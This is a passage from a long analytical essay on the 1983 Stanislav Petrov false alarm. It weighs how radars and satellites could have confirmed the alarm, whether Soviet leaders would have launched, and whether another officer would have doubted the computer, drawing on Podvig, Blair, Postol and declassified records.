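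The reply therefore holds when a leader is prepared to launch before any warhead has exploded, must decide before independent evidence arrives, and hears no dissent from the people who have seen the data. It is weaker if any of these conditions is missing. A leader whose submarines will survive the attack can wait, and a leader whose officer phones to say the alarm is false has a second opinion, even if it is only a hunch.

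On Podvig's account, the reply fits the United States better than the Soviet Union. He says the American system is built to allow launch on warning, which planners saw as the only way to save their land-based missiles from a first strike. The Soviet military expected hours or days of tension before any nuclear war, during which it could raise the alert level of its forces and make them harder to destroy. A surprise attack in September 1983 would not have given it that time. Even then, the leadership would have had radars as well as satellites. The value of Petrov's assessment therefore depended partly on how soon those radars could have confirmed or contradicted the alarm.

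## What other sensors could have confirmed, and when

In 1983 the Soviet Union had several possible ways to check a satellite warning. The quickest took a minute or two. The radars on the Soviet border could not confirm or refute a warning for about 15 minutes, and Petrov made his decision before then.

### Why the second sensor should be of a different kind

Corroboration means confirming a warning with a second, physically different kind of sensor. Podvig calls the combination of satellites and radars "dual phenomenology" in *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022). A satellite's infrared telescope detects the heat of a rocket engine during the few minutes it burns, while a radar detects the radio waves it bounces off the warhead as it later coasts through space. Whatever fools one of them is therefore unlikely to fool the other.

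Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a satellite and a radar each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false alarm in some short period. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong once in a million periods. But two satellites of the same type have the same kind of detector, run the same software and are exposed to the same Sun, so an error in one is more likely to occur in the other. If the second satellite has a 1 in 10 chance of being fooled when the first is, both will be wrong once in 10,000 periods, a hundred times as often.

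This makes a second satellite a much weaker confirmation. Suppose each sensor would detect a real attack nine times in ten. A radar report is then 900 times as likely in a real attack as in a false alarm (0.9 ÷ 0.001), but a second satellite's report is only nine times as likely (0.9 ÷ 0.1).

If they detect nothing, a radar and a second satellite provide almost equally strong evidence against an attack. Each would miss a real attack one time in ten, and each would usually detect nothing during a false alarm. The odds of a real attack therefore fall by a factor of about ten after a negative radar result, and by a factor of nine after a negative result from a second satellite. No missiles had been launched on 26 September 1983, so another satellite with a clear view could have been almost as useful as a radar, and much faster.

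### The crew watching the picture

The fastest check was at Serpukhov-15 itself, where the operators watched the satellite's picture in real time and saw no missile plume. They would have had roughly two minutes to spot each missile, because it would have come into view about a minute after launch and a solid-fuelled missile like the American Minuteman burns for only about three minutes.

The centre's staff may have known what to look for, because they had probably seen real launches. Podvig notes that until 1981 the satellites flew in orbits from which they could not watch the operational missile fields, and were most likely observing American test launches from Vandenberg in California.

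Still, the picture was only partly independent of the alarm. It came from different telescopes, and people rather than a program judged it, but the telescopes were on the same satellite and faced the same glare. It was also daytime in Montana, and a plume is harder to see against a bright background. The operators could have missed a real missile, so their failure to see one made an attack less likely but didn't rule it out.

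Petrov's interviews conflict on whether he was allowed to use the monitor operators' report. PIR Center notes that in the film about him, he holds off until the last moment, waiting to hear from the soldiers at the monitors. The interviews are compatible if the rule was that the operators could not cancel an alarm, because their report could still influence the officer who heard it. This is a guess, since nobody has published the rule.

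### Other Oko satellites

The designers had planned for several satellites to watch the missile fields at once. According to Podvig, they chose nine orbital planes mainly to reduce the chance that direct sunlight or reflections off clouds would blind every satellite in position. They had apparently considered that glare could hide a missile, but not that it could be mistaken for one.

Seven satellites were working in September 1983, and each could watch for about six hours a day, so an average of 1.75 were watching at any moment. There was a fair chance that a second satellite could see Montana when the alarm sounded. It would have been at a different point on its orbit, where the Sun, the clouds and the telescope might not have lined up, and it could have detected a real launch as quickly as Cosmos 1382.

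No published account gives readings from a second Oko satellite or establishes that one was in position. This is a serious gap, because a second satellite was the only other sensor that could have cast real doubt on the alarm in the first few minutes.

### Radars that see over the horizon

A radar that could detect launches in America would have been better still. The Soviet plan of 1972 included over-the-horizon radars, which see beyond the curve of the Earth by bouncing radio waves off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. In principle, they could detect a missile almost immediately after launch, using a different physical method from Oko's.

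In practice, the over-the-horizon radars never worked well enough. Podvig writes that they played no significant role in the warning system, so there is no reason to think they contributed anything that night. According to a footnote in PIR Center's article, the main warning centre used them to check satellite alarms, but the author may have confused them with the ordinary border radars, which specialists call above-the-horizon radars.

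### The radars on the border

These radars, known in the West as Hen House, stood at six sites: Olenegorsk in the Arctic, Skrunda in Latvia, Mukachevo and Sevastopol in Ukraine, Balkhash in Kazakhstan, and Mishelevka near Irkutsk. The last of them began operating in January 1979. Two radars of a newer type, at Pechora in northern Russia and Gabala in Azerbaijan, were five years late and began operating only in 1984 and 1985. The radars of the Moscow missile-defence system also fed into the network.

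Podvig writes that the radar network did not cover approaches from the north and north-west, and missiles from Montana would have come over the Arctic. The Olenegorsk and Skrunda radars did cover part of that direction. A massive attack could not have avoided every radar, but a few missiles might have. The lack of radar detections was therefore stronger evidence against the huge first strike that Petrov had been taught to expect than against the five missiles on his screen.

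The radars detected nothing unusual that night. Physics Today mentions this alongside Petrov's doubts about the satellites, and other retellings count it among his reasons. But it could not have been a good reason when he phoned, within about five minutes of the alarm. Real missiles would still have been far below the radars' horizon, so the radars would have shown nothing even if an attack had been under way.

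### How many minutes were left

How late the radars would have been follows from the curve of the Earth. A radar on the ground can detect a warhead at height *h* only within a distance of about √(2*Rh* + *h*²), where *R* is the Earth's radius. With a radius of 6,371 km and a height of 1,200 km, roughly the peak for a missile on this route, the distance is about 4,100 km. A warhead that moves at 5 to 7 km a second covers it in 10 to 14 minutes, and needs a few more to reach a target further inland. That fits the 15 minutes of radar warning that Forden and colleagues give as the most the Soviet leaders could expect. (The trade publication Army Recognition says that today's Russian radars track missiles at 4,000 to 6,000 km.)

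Carrying out a launch order would take up some of those minutes. Theodore Postol, the MIT physicist who wrote about the false alarm with Forden and Podvig, estimates how long each step takes in his lecture slides, *A Route to Armageddon* (2022). The radars need a minute to track the targets and calculate their course. Sending and checking the launch order takes 2 to 4 minutes, the missile crews' procedures take 1 to 3, and the missile needs another minute to get clear of its silo. Any order to retaliate must therefore go out 4 to 8 minutes before the enemy warheads arrive.

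The table applies these figures to a land-based missile with a 30-minute flight and a submarine missile with a 17-minute flight, the low end of Podvig's range of 17 to 22 minutes for a submarine missile aimed at Moscow. Postol says radar would give Russian leaders 7 to 8 minutes of warning of such an attack, and the table uses 8. His figure is for the Trident II, which the US Navy did not yet have in 1983, so the last column is only a rough guide to that year.

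| Minutes after launch | Land-based missile | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Oko raises the alarm | 1 | Never |
| Warhead comes into the radars' view | 15 | 9 |
| Radars have tracked it | 16 | 10 |
| Last moment to order a launch before impact | 22 to 26 | 9 to 13 |
| Impact | 30 | 17 |
| **Minutes to decide after the radar track** | **6 to 10** | **0 to 3** |

If the supposed missiles were land-based, the radars could have shown the first alarm to be false about 16 minutes after the reported launch. The computer reported the other four launches within a few minutes of the first, so ruling those out would have taken until perhaps minute 20, close to the 23 minutes that Petrov remembered waiting. Until then, his superiors would have had only the satellite's alarm, his opinion, and whatever they knew of the operators' picture.

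But 6 to 10 minutes would have remained after that. Even a government that intended to fire before the first warhead landed could have waited for the radars. This supports Podvig's view that someone further up the chain would certainly have recognised the alarm as false. Hendrickx, in *EKS*, a detailed study of Russia's warning satellites, says only that the higher command could well have called off the alarm for lack of radar data. His wording seems safer, because we can calculate how much time commanders had but not how they would have used it while frightened.

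A submarine attack left almost no such margin. Oko could not detect launches at sea, so the radars would have provided the only warning. If they had raised a false alarm, no satellite could have contradicted it directly, and there would have been at most three minutes to think. The Petrov episode was in this sense one of the easier cases, because the satellite alarm was for slower missiles and the radars could still check it.

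### Russia's warning sensors in 2025 and 2026

Russia has since replaced Oko with satellites called Tundra. It launched six between 2015 and 2022, and the full system is supposed to have ten. Podvig tracks them on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, and his estimates have changed a good deal.

*Space segment of Russia's early-warning system* (March 2025) counted three working satellites and suggested that their coverage might not be very reliable. *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system* (2025) reported that by late December only one showed no clear signs of failure. The others seemed to have stopped making the regular manoeuvres that keep a satellite in its proper orbit.

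Four days later he partly withdrew this in *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026). Jonathan McDowell had pointed out that the high points of four satellites' orbits had barely moved. Scott Tilley had found that all four were still sending normal radio signals. They had also begun drifting west at the same time, around September 2025, which suggested a planned move. Podvig's test had worked for Oko, whose satellites had to hold their positions precisely to see missiles against the blackness of space. Tundra satellites can apparently detect a missile against the Earth's surface, so their positions can vary more. He accepted he might have been too hasty, though he still thought the constellation did not look healthy.

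His status page, *Early warning*, now lists four satellites as possibly operational in January 2026. Four should be enough to watch all likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably require all ten. He had expected the situation to become clearer within a few months, but the site's *Blog archive* lists no later post about the satellites.

The radars are in better shape than in 1983. The status page lists working early-warning radars at eleven sites, including Vorkuta and Pechora in the north. But in *Russian early-warning radar network in 2026* (August 2026), Podvig writes that a Ukrainian drone attack on 23 May 2024 appears to have damaged both radars at Armavir in southern Russia, and that nobody outside knows whether they are working again. The status page still lists them as operational. There were reports of an attack on the radar at Orsk three days after the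 Armavir attack. It is also unclear whether the old Hen House radar at Olenegorsk still works or whether its replacement has started operating.

### Postol's argument about weak satellite coverage

Postol thinks poor satellites make a false alarm from the radars more dangerous. His main example is from 25 January 1995, when the radar at Olenegorsk detected a research rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the Northern Lights. Gizmodo, a technology news site, reports that the rocket's path resembled that of a Trident missile launched from a submarine, that the Russian command went on higher alert, and that President Boris Yeltsin activated his "nuclear briefcase".

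A single missile could have been the opening of an attack, because a nuclear explosion high above the Earth can blind radars. Its X-rays ionise the air 60 to 80 km up, and that layer absorbs the radar's signal. If the rocket had been such a weapon, a mass launch from America should have followed. But Russia had a full set of nine Oko satellites watching the American missile fields, and they detected no launches, which Postol calls "the dog that didn't bark". This showed that the main attack was not coming, though it did not prove that the rocket was harmless.

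In 1983, radars could have shown that the satellite warning was false. Satellites helped to rule out a radar warning in 1995, and this kind of check is faster because a satellite watching the missile fields can show within a minute or two that nothing has been launched.

Postol also argues that without good satellites, Russia's leaders get a third to a quarter of the warning time that American leaders have. Radar gives them 7 or 8 minutes, which covers only the low end of the 7 to 13 minutes he allows for the unavoidable steps, including a short conference. He concludes that this has forced Russia to set up its weapons to launch automatically under certain conditions. That conclusion is an inference, since a country short of warning time can also rely on submarines and mobile missiles that would survive the attack.

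Postol may also be too pessimistic about Tundra. Podvig and Hendrickx both think it was built to look down at the Earth, but Postol infers from its elongated orbits that it still looks for missiles only at the edge of the Earth's disc, as Oko did. A satellite in such an orbit can look down if it has the right sensor. Looking down is difficult because sunlit cloud tops can be bright enough to hide a missile. Postol explains that American satellites used thousands of small detectors, each viewing a small enough patch of the Earth for the missile to stand out. If Tundra can do something similar, Russia can now check a radar alarm about a submarine missile, which the Soviet Union could not do in 1983, although with perhaps four satellites it could not count on doing so every time.

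Three Russian specialists, Alexei Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Victor Yesin, have answered criticism like Postol's before. In a reply included in his slides, they said that Russia could detect an attack in time and that the new satellites should be in place by 2020. As of 2026, Russia has launched only six of the planned ten.

Podvig rejects the alarm for a different reason. Russia had no early-warning satellites for several years after its old ones stopped working, and he argues that its military never depended on them as the Americans do. In 2003 he argued that further decay would only reduce the system's role in decisions. Part of that argument is now weaker, because he also thought it safe to assume that Russia would never have a radar network able to give early warning, and it has since built much of one. The Russian military may take alarms from the new radars more seriously because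 it has paid for them.

On balance, Postol is probably right that losing satellites makes a radar alarm harder to dismiss, although it also means fewer false alarms from satellites. How dangerous the loss is depends on whether the leadership would fire on a warning or wait for the first explosions.

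## Whether a passed-on alarm would have led to a launch

Podvig thinks the Soviet Union would not have launched if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. He argues that officers at three higher command posts would still have examined it, and that the leadership could at most have readied its forces, with any launch order waiting until there were nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command and former missile launch officer, thought the Soviet leaders would have retaliated. Nobody has published a Soviet document that settles the matter, so judging between the two views depends largely on where each man got his information.

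### The command posts above Petrov

Serpukhov-15 was the command centre of one division in the Third Early-Warning Army, whose other divisions ran the radars. As Podvig describes the chain, the division reported to the army's command post. The army added its own assessment and reported to the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces, then a separate branch of the Soviet military. That centre reported to the General Staff, the first level with authority to start the procedure for a nuclear strike.

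The alarm went up this chain automatically, so the posts could not hold it back. But each could follow it with its own assessment, as Petrov did, and the army's command post could also ask its radar divisions what they saw.

Podvig describes two earlier false alarms that tested these higher levels. Neither started the launch procedure. On 13 January 1978 a senior party official was visiting a radar site in the Far East. To demonstrate the system, the unit's commander ran its combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command post, including the General Staff's. The army's command post cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land. In March 1979 the system treated an American missile trajectory used for calibration as a real one.

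The seven minutes matter because Postol estimates that a country intending to fire before impact must give the order 4 to 8 minutes beforehand. Soviet leaders who intended to do so would have been close to their deadline in 1978, or past it. The known accounts mention no launch preparations, which suggests that the General Staff was not working to such a deadline.

These two cases are less reassuring about whether someone would have caught the 1983 error, because in both the army was looking at its own training or calibration data and could trace the mistake. In 1983 the crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. Podvig wrote in a 2022 essay for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project that someone would certainly have recognised the alarm as false. In his 2025 paper he called this only likely, which fits the evidence better.

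### What the preliminary command did

In peacetime the Soviet missile forces physically could not carry out a launch order, because links in the command system stayed disconnected until the preliminary command connected them.

In Podvig's account, the duty officer at the General Staff would check an alarm and then set up a conference call over a secure network called Kavkaz. The call probably had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send the preliminary command from their terminals, the "nuclear suitcases". A launch order and its codes could then reach the missiles, but somebody still had to send them.

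The command also permitted a reserve command post to order a launch, but only if that post had detected nuclear explosions and had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's main command post.

Because the preliminary command launched nothing, Podvig writes, the threshold for issuing it was "not prohibitively high". A confirmed alarm might well have been enough. The chance *b* that the leadership launches after a confirmed false alarm therefore has two parts:

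*b* = *p* × *q*

Here *p* is the chance that the leaders issue the preliminary command, and *q* is the chance that they then order a launch even though no warhead has landed. Podvig objects that *q* is practically zero, but his objection allows for a fairly high *p*.

A preliminary command issued in error would still have been dangerous, because it would have removed a safeguard against further mistakes. The Americans might also have noticed it. In *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2001), Podvig and his co-authors warn that putting forces on high alert can look like willingness to use them. They add that the Soviet Union raised its forces to high alert only a few times, on a limited scale, and that American intelligence did not detect it.

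### Waiting for the first explosion

The most specific evidence that Soviet leaders would have waited comes from Gennady Khromov, who had worked since the 1960s with the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw the Soviet arms industry. He handwrote comments in a copy of the 2001 book, and Podvig published two of them through the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019). Khromov distinguished three kinds of strike.

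| Russian term | When the launch order goes out | Usual English term |
|---|---|---|
| *Vstrechny udar* | Before any warhead has landed | Launch on warning |
| *Otvetno-vstrechny udar* | After the first explosions, with the attack still under way | Launch under attack |
| *Otvetny udar* | After the attack | Retaliation after riding out the attack |

According to Khromov, the time between detecting an attack and the first impact was for deciding on and preparing a response. The launch order could go out only after nuclear explosions on the country's territory.

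The Soviet Union built a warning system but planned to let the first warheads land before retaliating. Podvig traces this choice to the late 1960s, when rival missile design bureaus fought over strategy in a dispute known as the "small civil war". A government commission considered launch on warning and rejected it in favour of retaliating after absorbing an attack. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet silos, and Soviet radars could not give warning early enough for the leaders to be sure of deciding in time. The Soviet Union also thought it needed few surviving weapons. One Soviet document that Podvig cites assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

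In the early 1980s the military also began to prepare for launch under attack, hardening missiles so that they could take off while warheads were exploding around them. The R-36M2 heavy missile, known in the West as the SS-18 Mod 5, got a black coating that apparently helped it fly through a mushroom cloud. Khromov said this programme cost as much as the hardened silos of the early 1970s. The expense is good circumstantial evidence for his account, because a missile that leaves before the first impact has less need of such protection. But it does not rule out launch on warning, because a cautious planner might pay for both options.

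Waiting for explosions also seems to have been a rule that the leaders could break. Podvig accepts that the command system technically allowed launch on warning. According to the 2001 book, however, the leadership could send a launch order only after the warning system had issued a "missile attack" signal, which required radars to confirm the satellites' detections. The computer at Serpukhov-15 used the same words for its alarm, but a satellite detection alone would not have met this condition. For a first strike, the supreme commander and the defence minister could bypass this requirement by ordering the central command post to generate the signal by hand.

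A reader of the 2019 post asked Podvig whether the General Secretary could have skipped the preliminary command and launched at once. Podvig replied that he could not, and that the designers had made sure the General Secretary did not have sole authority. A launch after the false alarm would therefore have required several men to agree to break their own rule.

### What Lata and the Russian government said

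Vasily Lata, the retired general whom the PIR Center article quotes against Petrov, gives a different reason for thinking the night was safe. He says the satellite system was in pilot operation and was not part of the control loop. If so, *b* was close to zero whatever the leaders planned, because the alarm could not have led to a launch.

The automatic alarm and the system's acceptance in 1982 are both evidence against this. Lata also says the satellites had "just been commissioned", which would normally mean the trials were over. He may have meant the connection that switched on the leaders' terminals by "control loop". In that case the alarm could have reached duty officers at the General Staff while the terminals stayed off. This is a guess, and Lata gave his account by correspondence in February 2020, more than 36 years after the event.

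It is easier to accept the article's claim that the main warning centre, not the duty officer, was responsible for analysis. According to the article, the centre informed the supreme commander and the defence minister only if other sensors confirmed a launch. Podvig also puts the authoritative assessment at a level above Serpukhov-15, although he thinks the raw alarm went further than the article says before anyone had confirmed it.

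The Russian government made a similar argument in January 2006, when Petrov received an award at the United Nations in New York. Russia's UN mission said in a press release that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war. It added that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could decide, or even consider deciding, to use nuclear weapons based on data from a single system, and that several sources, such as radars, satellites and intelligence reports, would have to agree.

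A government has an obvious interest in saying that its leaders could not even consider a nuclear response without confirmation from a second system, and the statement is too sweeping. According to the 2001 book, the "missile attack" signal could be based on radar data alone for an attack from the sea, which Oko could not detect, though the criteria were stricter and the tracking time longer. The preliminary command would also have been of little use in a surprise attack if leaders had always needed a second system's confirmation before considering a response.

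### Why Blair thought they would have fired

Blair thought the top Soviet leadership would have decided to retaliate if told of an attack and given a couple of minutes to decide. In remarks reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *1983 Soviet nuclear false alarm incident* (2003), he described the whole Soviet system, not just the Kremlin or the KGB, as "geared to expect an attack and to retaliate very quickly to it". He thought the Petrov incident was the closest his country had come to accidental nuclear war.

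The underlying argument is that a leader who waits for explosions may be dead before he can give an order, or may have no working line to his missiles. Frightened leaders will therefore abandon a plan that depends on waiting. Blair (2014) cites declassified American studies, obtained by the writer Eric Schlosser, which all concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the American leadership and cut its communications. He says that both sides were equally exposed, that both kept this secret, and that stable deterrence based on a second strike was a "Cold War fiction".

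The argument is persuasive because it does not depend on what the procedure was. Oleg Kalugin, a former head of foreign counter-intelligence at the KGB, said the danger at the time was that Soviet leaders thought the Americans might attack, so they had better attack first. Leaders who thought this way would not have waited for an explosion.

But the studies Blair cites are about the vulnerability of American leaders. Soviet planners responded to their own leaders' vulnerability by preparing reserve command posts that could order a launch after those leaders were dead, which gave the leaders a reason not to hurry. This argument is weaker for 1983 than for later years, because Perimeter, the system meant to guarantee that such an order got through, did not enter service until 1985.

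Blair's figure of a couple of minutes would be about right for missiles from a submarine close to the Soviet coast. The missiles reported on 26 September were supposedly coming from Montana, so the leaders could have waited for the radars and still had several minutes left. The Pershings did not arrive in Europe until November. Five missiles could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, and Khromov told Podvig that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated even after a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident.

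The Norwegian research rocket incident of 1995 supports Blair less than it seems to. In PBS's *Russian Roulette*, he says that Russia by then relied heavily on launching quickly and allowed itself 10 minutes to detect an attack, assess it and decide. The Federation of American Scientists similarly says the Russians realised their mistake after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a decision. Podvig doubts President Yeltsin's claim to have used his nuclear suitcase. He writes that no disinterested and knowledgeable source has confirmed that the terminals were turned on that day and, citing a 2014 letter from Blair, that somebody may have demonstrated one to Yeltsin the next day.

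### What the two views rest on

Podvig has the better evidence about procedure, but not much of it. He relies on Khromov's notes, a 2002 interview with Khromov, a 2003 book about nuclear command by Valery Yarynich, a former officer of the Soviet missile forces, and a few Soviet documents about weapons and planning. He also reasons from the equipment, arguing for instance that gaps in radar coverage would have made launch on warning a poor plan. Khromov died in 2007, so nobody can question him further.

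Podvig has also changed his mind. Podvig (1994) called launch on warning a significant part of both American and Soviet strategy. The 2001 book still listed it among the main Soviet options, though according to a note there was "almost no information" about the command system, and much of the description came from Blair. By 2003, Podvig was arguing that the Soviet Union had never considered launch on warning its primary option, though he acknowledged that almost all Western observers had concluded it was one of the main options. He later explained that American debates had shaped the book's terminology and that Khromov had corrected it.

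Podvig's earlier agreement with Blair is weak support for Blair's account, because Podvig was partly repeating him. Podvig's later account is somewhat more credible because he gave up a view he had published after an insider corrected him on a specific point.

Blair predicts how people would have behaved in 1983 based on their fears and their vulnerability, and no document is likely to prove or disprove his claim. Podvig's evidence shows what the leaders had planned to do, but people who think they are about to die may not follow their plans. Podvig is overconfident when he writes that nobody would have launched anything on an alarm alone. In the same essay, he concedes that we do not know what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

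A confirmed alarm probably would not have led to a launch. A launch would have required errors or panic at several levels, and the leaders would have had to agree to ignore their own procedure and respond to five missiles before the radars had shown whether they existed. A mistaken preliminary command is much easier to imagine. None of this makes *q* zero, and even a very small chance of nuclear war justifies paying an officer to check alarms.

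### Russian and American plans today

The premise that a passed-on alarm would lead to a launch may be truer now than it was in 1983. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine allows the use of nuclear weapons on "receipt of reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies. In 2024 the government added a second case, reliable data on a massive launch of "air and space attack means", which include aircraft and cruise missiles. Podvig reads these passages as clearly indicating that Russia could launch based on its warning system alone.

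It is much less clear whether Russia would do so. The doctrine permits a response without requiring one, and Podvig suggests that this may have been meant to make an attacker less certain. He sees no sign that the considerations behind the Soviet choice have changed. Russia's radars are better, but the distances are the same. In 2019 he asked whether Russia now had a launch-on-warning option, and his short answer was "we don't really know". He has long taken the danger seriously, and in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig 2006) he counted a launch after a false alarm among the serious risks of both countries' arsenals.

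The premise that a passed-on alarm would lead to a launch has long been more plausible for the United States. The National Security Archive (2019) traces the pressure for speed to early Cold War planners, who wanted to destroy Soviet air defences, command centres and missile and air bases as soon as they had warning. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Blair dates the present procedure to the early 1960s. By then, missiles could arrive in 30 minutes, or 15 from a submarine, and planners wanted the president to be able to respond before the missiles destroyed the command system.

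Bob Corker, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, opened a hearing (2017) by saying that the United States had planned how to launch its missiles in the few minutes before Soviet warheads could hit. The president alone gives the order, and nobody can revoke it once it has been sent and verified. The Soviet system, as Podvig describes it, required several leaders to agree to a launch. Fewer people can stop an American president from acting on a mistaken assessment.

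American officials call this option "launch under attack", a confusing term because the Pentagon uses it to mean firing while the enemy's missiles are still in flight. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States kept this capability but did not rely on it, since its forces could withstand a first attack and still respond. A country that can launch on warning also does not necessarily do so at every alarm. The Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, counted 20,784 false indications of missile attack in American warning systems from 1977 to 1984, and no launch followed any of them.

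Neither country has said publicly how much confirmation it would require. Russia's doctrine does not define "reliable data," and the 2024 addition makes assessment harder. In 1983, Petrov had to judge whether any missiles existed. An officer or program that detects many aircraft and cruise missiles must also judge whether they amount to a massive attack, and perhaps whether they carry nuclear warheads, since the doctrine does not explicitly require that they do.

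## Whether another Soviet officer would have done the same

Petrov thought another officer would have raised the alarm. "They were lucky it was me on shift that night," he says in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), an interview for the thirtieth anniversary. If he was right, the correct call depended on who was on duty, and the episode is a poor basis for a general policy of trusting officers.

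### The case that Petrov was unusual

Petrov's main reason was his education. He told the BBC that he was the only officer in his team with a civilian education, while the others were professional soldiers who had been taught "to give and obey orders". A profile in the Sun Journal, an American newspaper, similarly describes him as more scientist than military man, and says he worked on the first Soviet early-warning satellites. People who have worked on a system usually know some of the ways it fails, and an article in the AI Incident Database calls him a software engineer who did not yet completely trust the new computer system.

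Some retellings add that Petrov had helped write the instructions for the officers on duty. This would matter because somebody who wrote the rules knows which were guesswork and may feel freer to depart from them. But the claim is unconfirmed, so it is safer to leave it out of the argument. The claim does not appear in the BBC interview, where it would have supported his point about being different from his colleagues, or in PIR Center's list of things he said about himself.

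The incentives also favoured confirming the alarm. Petrov told the BBC that nobody would have said a word against him if he had reported an attack. The protocol required him to rely on the computer, and the satellite operators, who had registered no missiles, were only a support service. If he called the alarm false and was wrong, the mistake would be his alone, so an officer who mainly wanted to stay out of trouble would not have taken that risk.

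Another officer might have neither dismissed the alarm nor confirmed the attack. The alarm had already gone up the chain automatically, so a less confident officer could have told his superiors that the computer reported five launches, that his operators saw nothing, and that he did not know which to believe. They would have lacked a firm judgement, but he would not have wrongly told them that an attack was under way. Petrov's comparison leaves out this middle course, which is perhaps what an average officer would have done.

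Petrov's own estimate of the odds suggests that the decision was close. If he really thought the chance of an attack was 50-50, a colleague who trusted the computer slightly more would have judged the warning more likely real than false. But Petrov gave that estimate long afterwards, and people rarely remember their past uncertainty accurately.

Petrov's engineering background is a weaker explanation for his doubt than it seems, because engineers can also trust computers too much. Horowitz and colleagues describe VRYAN, a KGB computer program that compared American and Soviet strength to warn Soviet leaders when they would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to send in reports that matched their leaders' fears, and the program's results then reinforced those fears. Many of the leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made the program's figures more credible to them.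 Petrov's knowledge of the particular warning system he worked with therefore explains his doubt better than a general engineering background does.

### The case that doubt was ordinary

Most of Petrov's reasons were available to anyone on the shift. Forden and colleagues write that the Soviet Union had rushed the new system's hardware into service with flaws. Petrov knew about them, and the other officers at Serpukhov-15 almost certainly did too. Podvig writes that false alarms happened all the time, although this one seems to have been more serious than most. Anyone with the same training could have made the five-missile argument.

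The Soviet leadership also knew that a warning computer could report an attack that was not happening. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to President Carter after an American false alarm in 1979, calling it "fraught with a tremendous danger". We do not know whether this knowledge reached the officers on duty.

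Petrov also had a crew around him, and the Sun Journal puts 80 technicians and 40 officers in the control room. When the siren went off, they jumped up and looked towards his post on a mezzanine, and he shouted into an intercom for them to sit down and get on with their work. A press article in the National Security Archive's collection adds that another officer shouted at Petrov to remain calm and do his job. Fjærtoft (2013) argues in *When personal courage saved the world* that group dynamics, rather than geopolitical considerations, govern decisions like this one. If so, whether another officer would have done the same depends partly on the crew. The same operators would have told a different commander that they saw no missiles, but a frightened crew could also have pushed him towards confirming the alarm.

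Vasily Lata, the retired general who disputes much of Petrov's story, told PIR Center that the officers on duty had no experience of the new complex and were completely surprised by an effect they could not have expected. This can support either side. Inexperienced officers may rely on the screen and the rulebook because they do not know what an error looks like, which would make Petrov, with his technical background, a lucky exception. But inexperienced officers have also had no time to learn to trust the machine, and if Lata is right that the system was still in pilot operation, they had good reason to expect faults.

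Lata's description also applies to Petrov. If he was as inexperienced and surprised as everyone else, he judged the alarm correctly without any special preparation, and others might have too. Lata describes the officers as surprised, while Podvig describes false alarms as frequent. These accounts are in some tension, but both can be right if the usual false alarms were single, brief glitches and nobody had yet seen five launches in a row that the computer rated as highly reliable.

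Many of Petrov's colleagues would probably have doubted the alarm, but fewer would have telephoned headquarters and flatly called it false, because that meant taking responsibility for a doubt they could more safely have kept to themselves. Neither guess supports the premise that officers would *reliably* do what Petrov did.

### How other crews handled false alarms

The nearest match is the alarm of 5 October 1960, which came from an American radar at Thule in Greenland. *Man and Machine*, a student essay (Ahuja, 2013), quotes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's account of it. The radar picked up echoes from the rising moon and reported them as missiles from Siberia. The alarm reached the war room in Colorado Springs at level 5, which meant a 99.9 per cent likelihood of attack. Roy Slemon, the deputy commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, judged it false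 because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Slemon also knew that the radar had been operating for only four days, and the map showed no predicted impact areas.

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's computers reported a Soviet attack. American bombers and missiles went on full alert and the emergency command plane took off, as Kimball (2019) recounts in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*. Radar and satellite reports then showed that there was no attack. Newspapers blamed a training tape loaded by mistake, but the National Security Archive says the cause was software for simulating a Soviet attack.

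The alarm of 3 June 1980 reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, whose military assistant woke him at 3 a.m. to report 2,200 Soviet missiles. Kimball writes that Brzezinski was one minute from calling Carter to recommend retaliation when he heard that the alarm was false. (Kimball also blames simulation software for this alarm, but he may have confused it with the one in November.)

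The 1995 alarm over the Norwegian rocket reached President Yeltsin, by his own account, and the clear satellite picture helped end it.

Slemon, who served in the opposing military, reasoned much as Petrov did. Both knew that their system was new and asked whether an attack made sense, so this ability was hardly unique to Petrov. But Slemon was a senior commander with a map that contradicted the alarm, and he did not have to persuade anxious superiors over the telephone.

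The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 are less encouraging. Nobody at the bottom of the chain stopped them, and one put the nuclear forces on alert while the other nearly reached the president. People stopped the 1979 alarm, and apparently the 1980 one too, by checking other information. According to the National Security Archive, the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Carter afterwards that false warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would keep them from getting out of control. In 1979 those safeguards worked because people had several sensors to consult. That is much less demanding than expecting one officer to reject an alarm before a second sensor can confirm or contradict it.

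The best Soviet comparison is the training-mode alarm of January 1978, which the army's command post cancelled after it had reached the General Staff. Other Soviet officers could therefore overrule a warning that everyone above them had already seen, although the 1978 alarm was easier to trace than Petrov's.

### Why the record cannot settle the question

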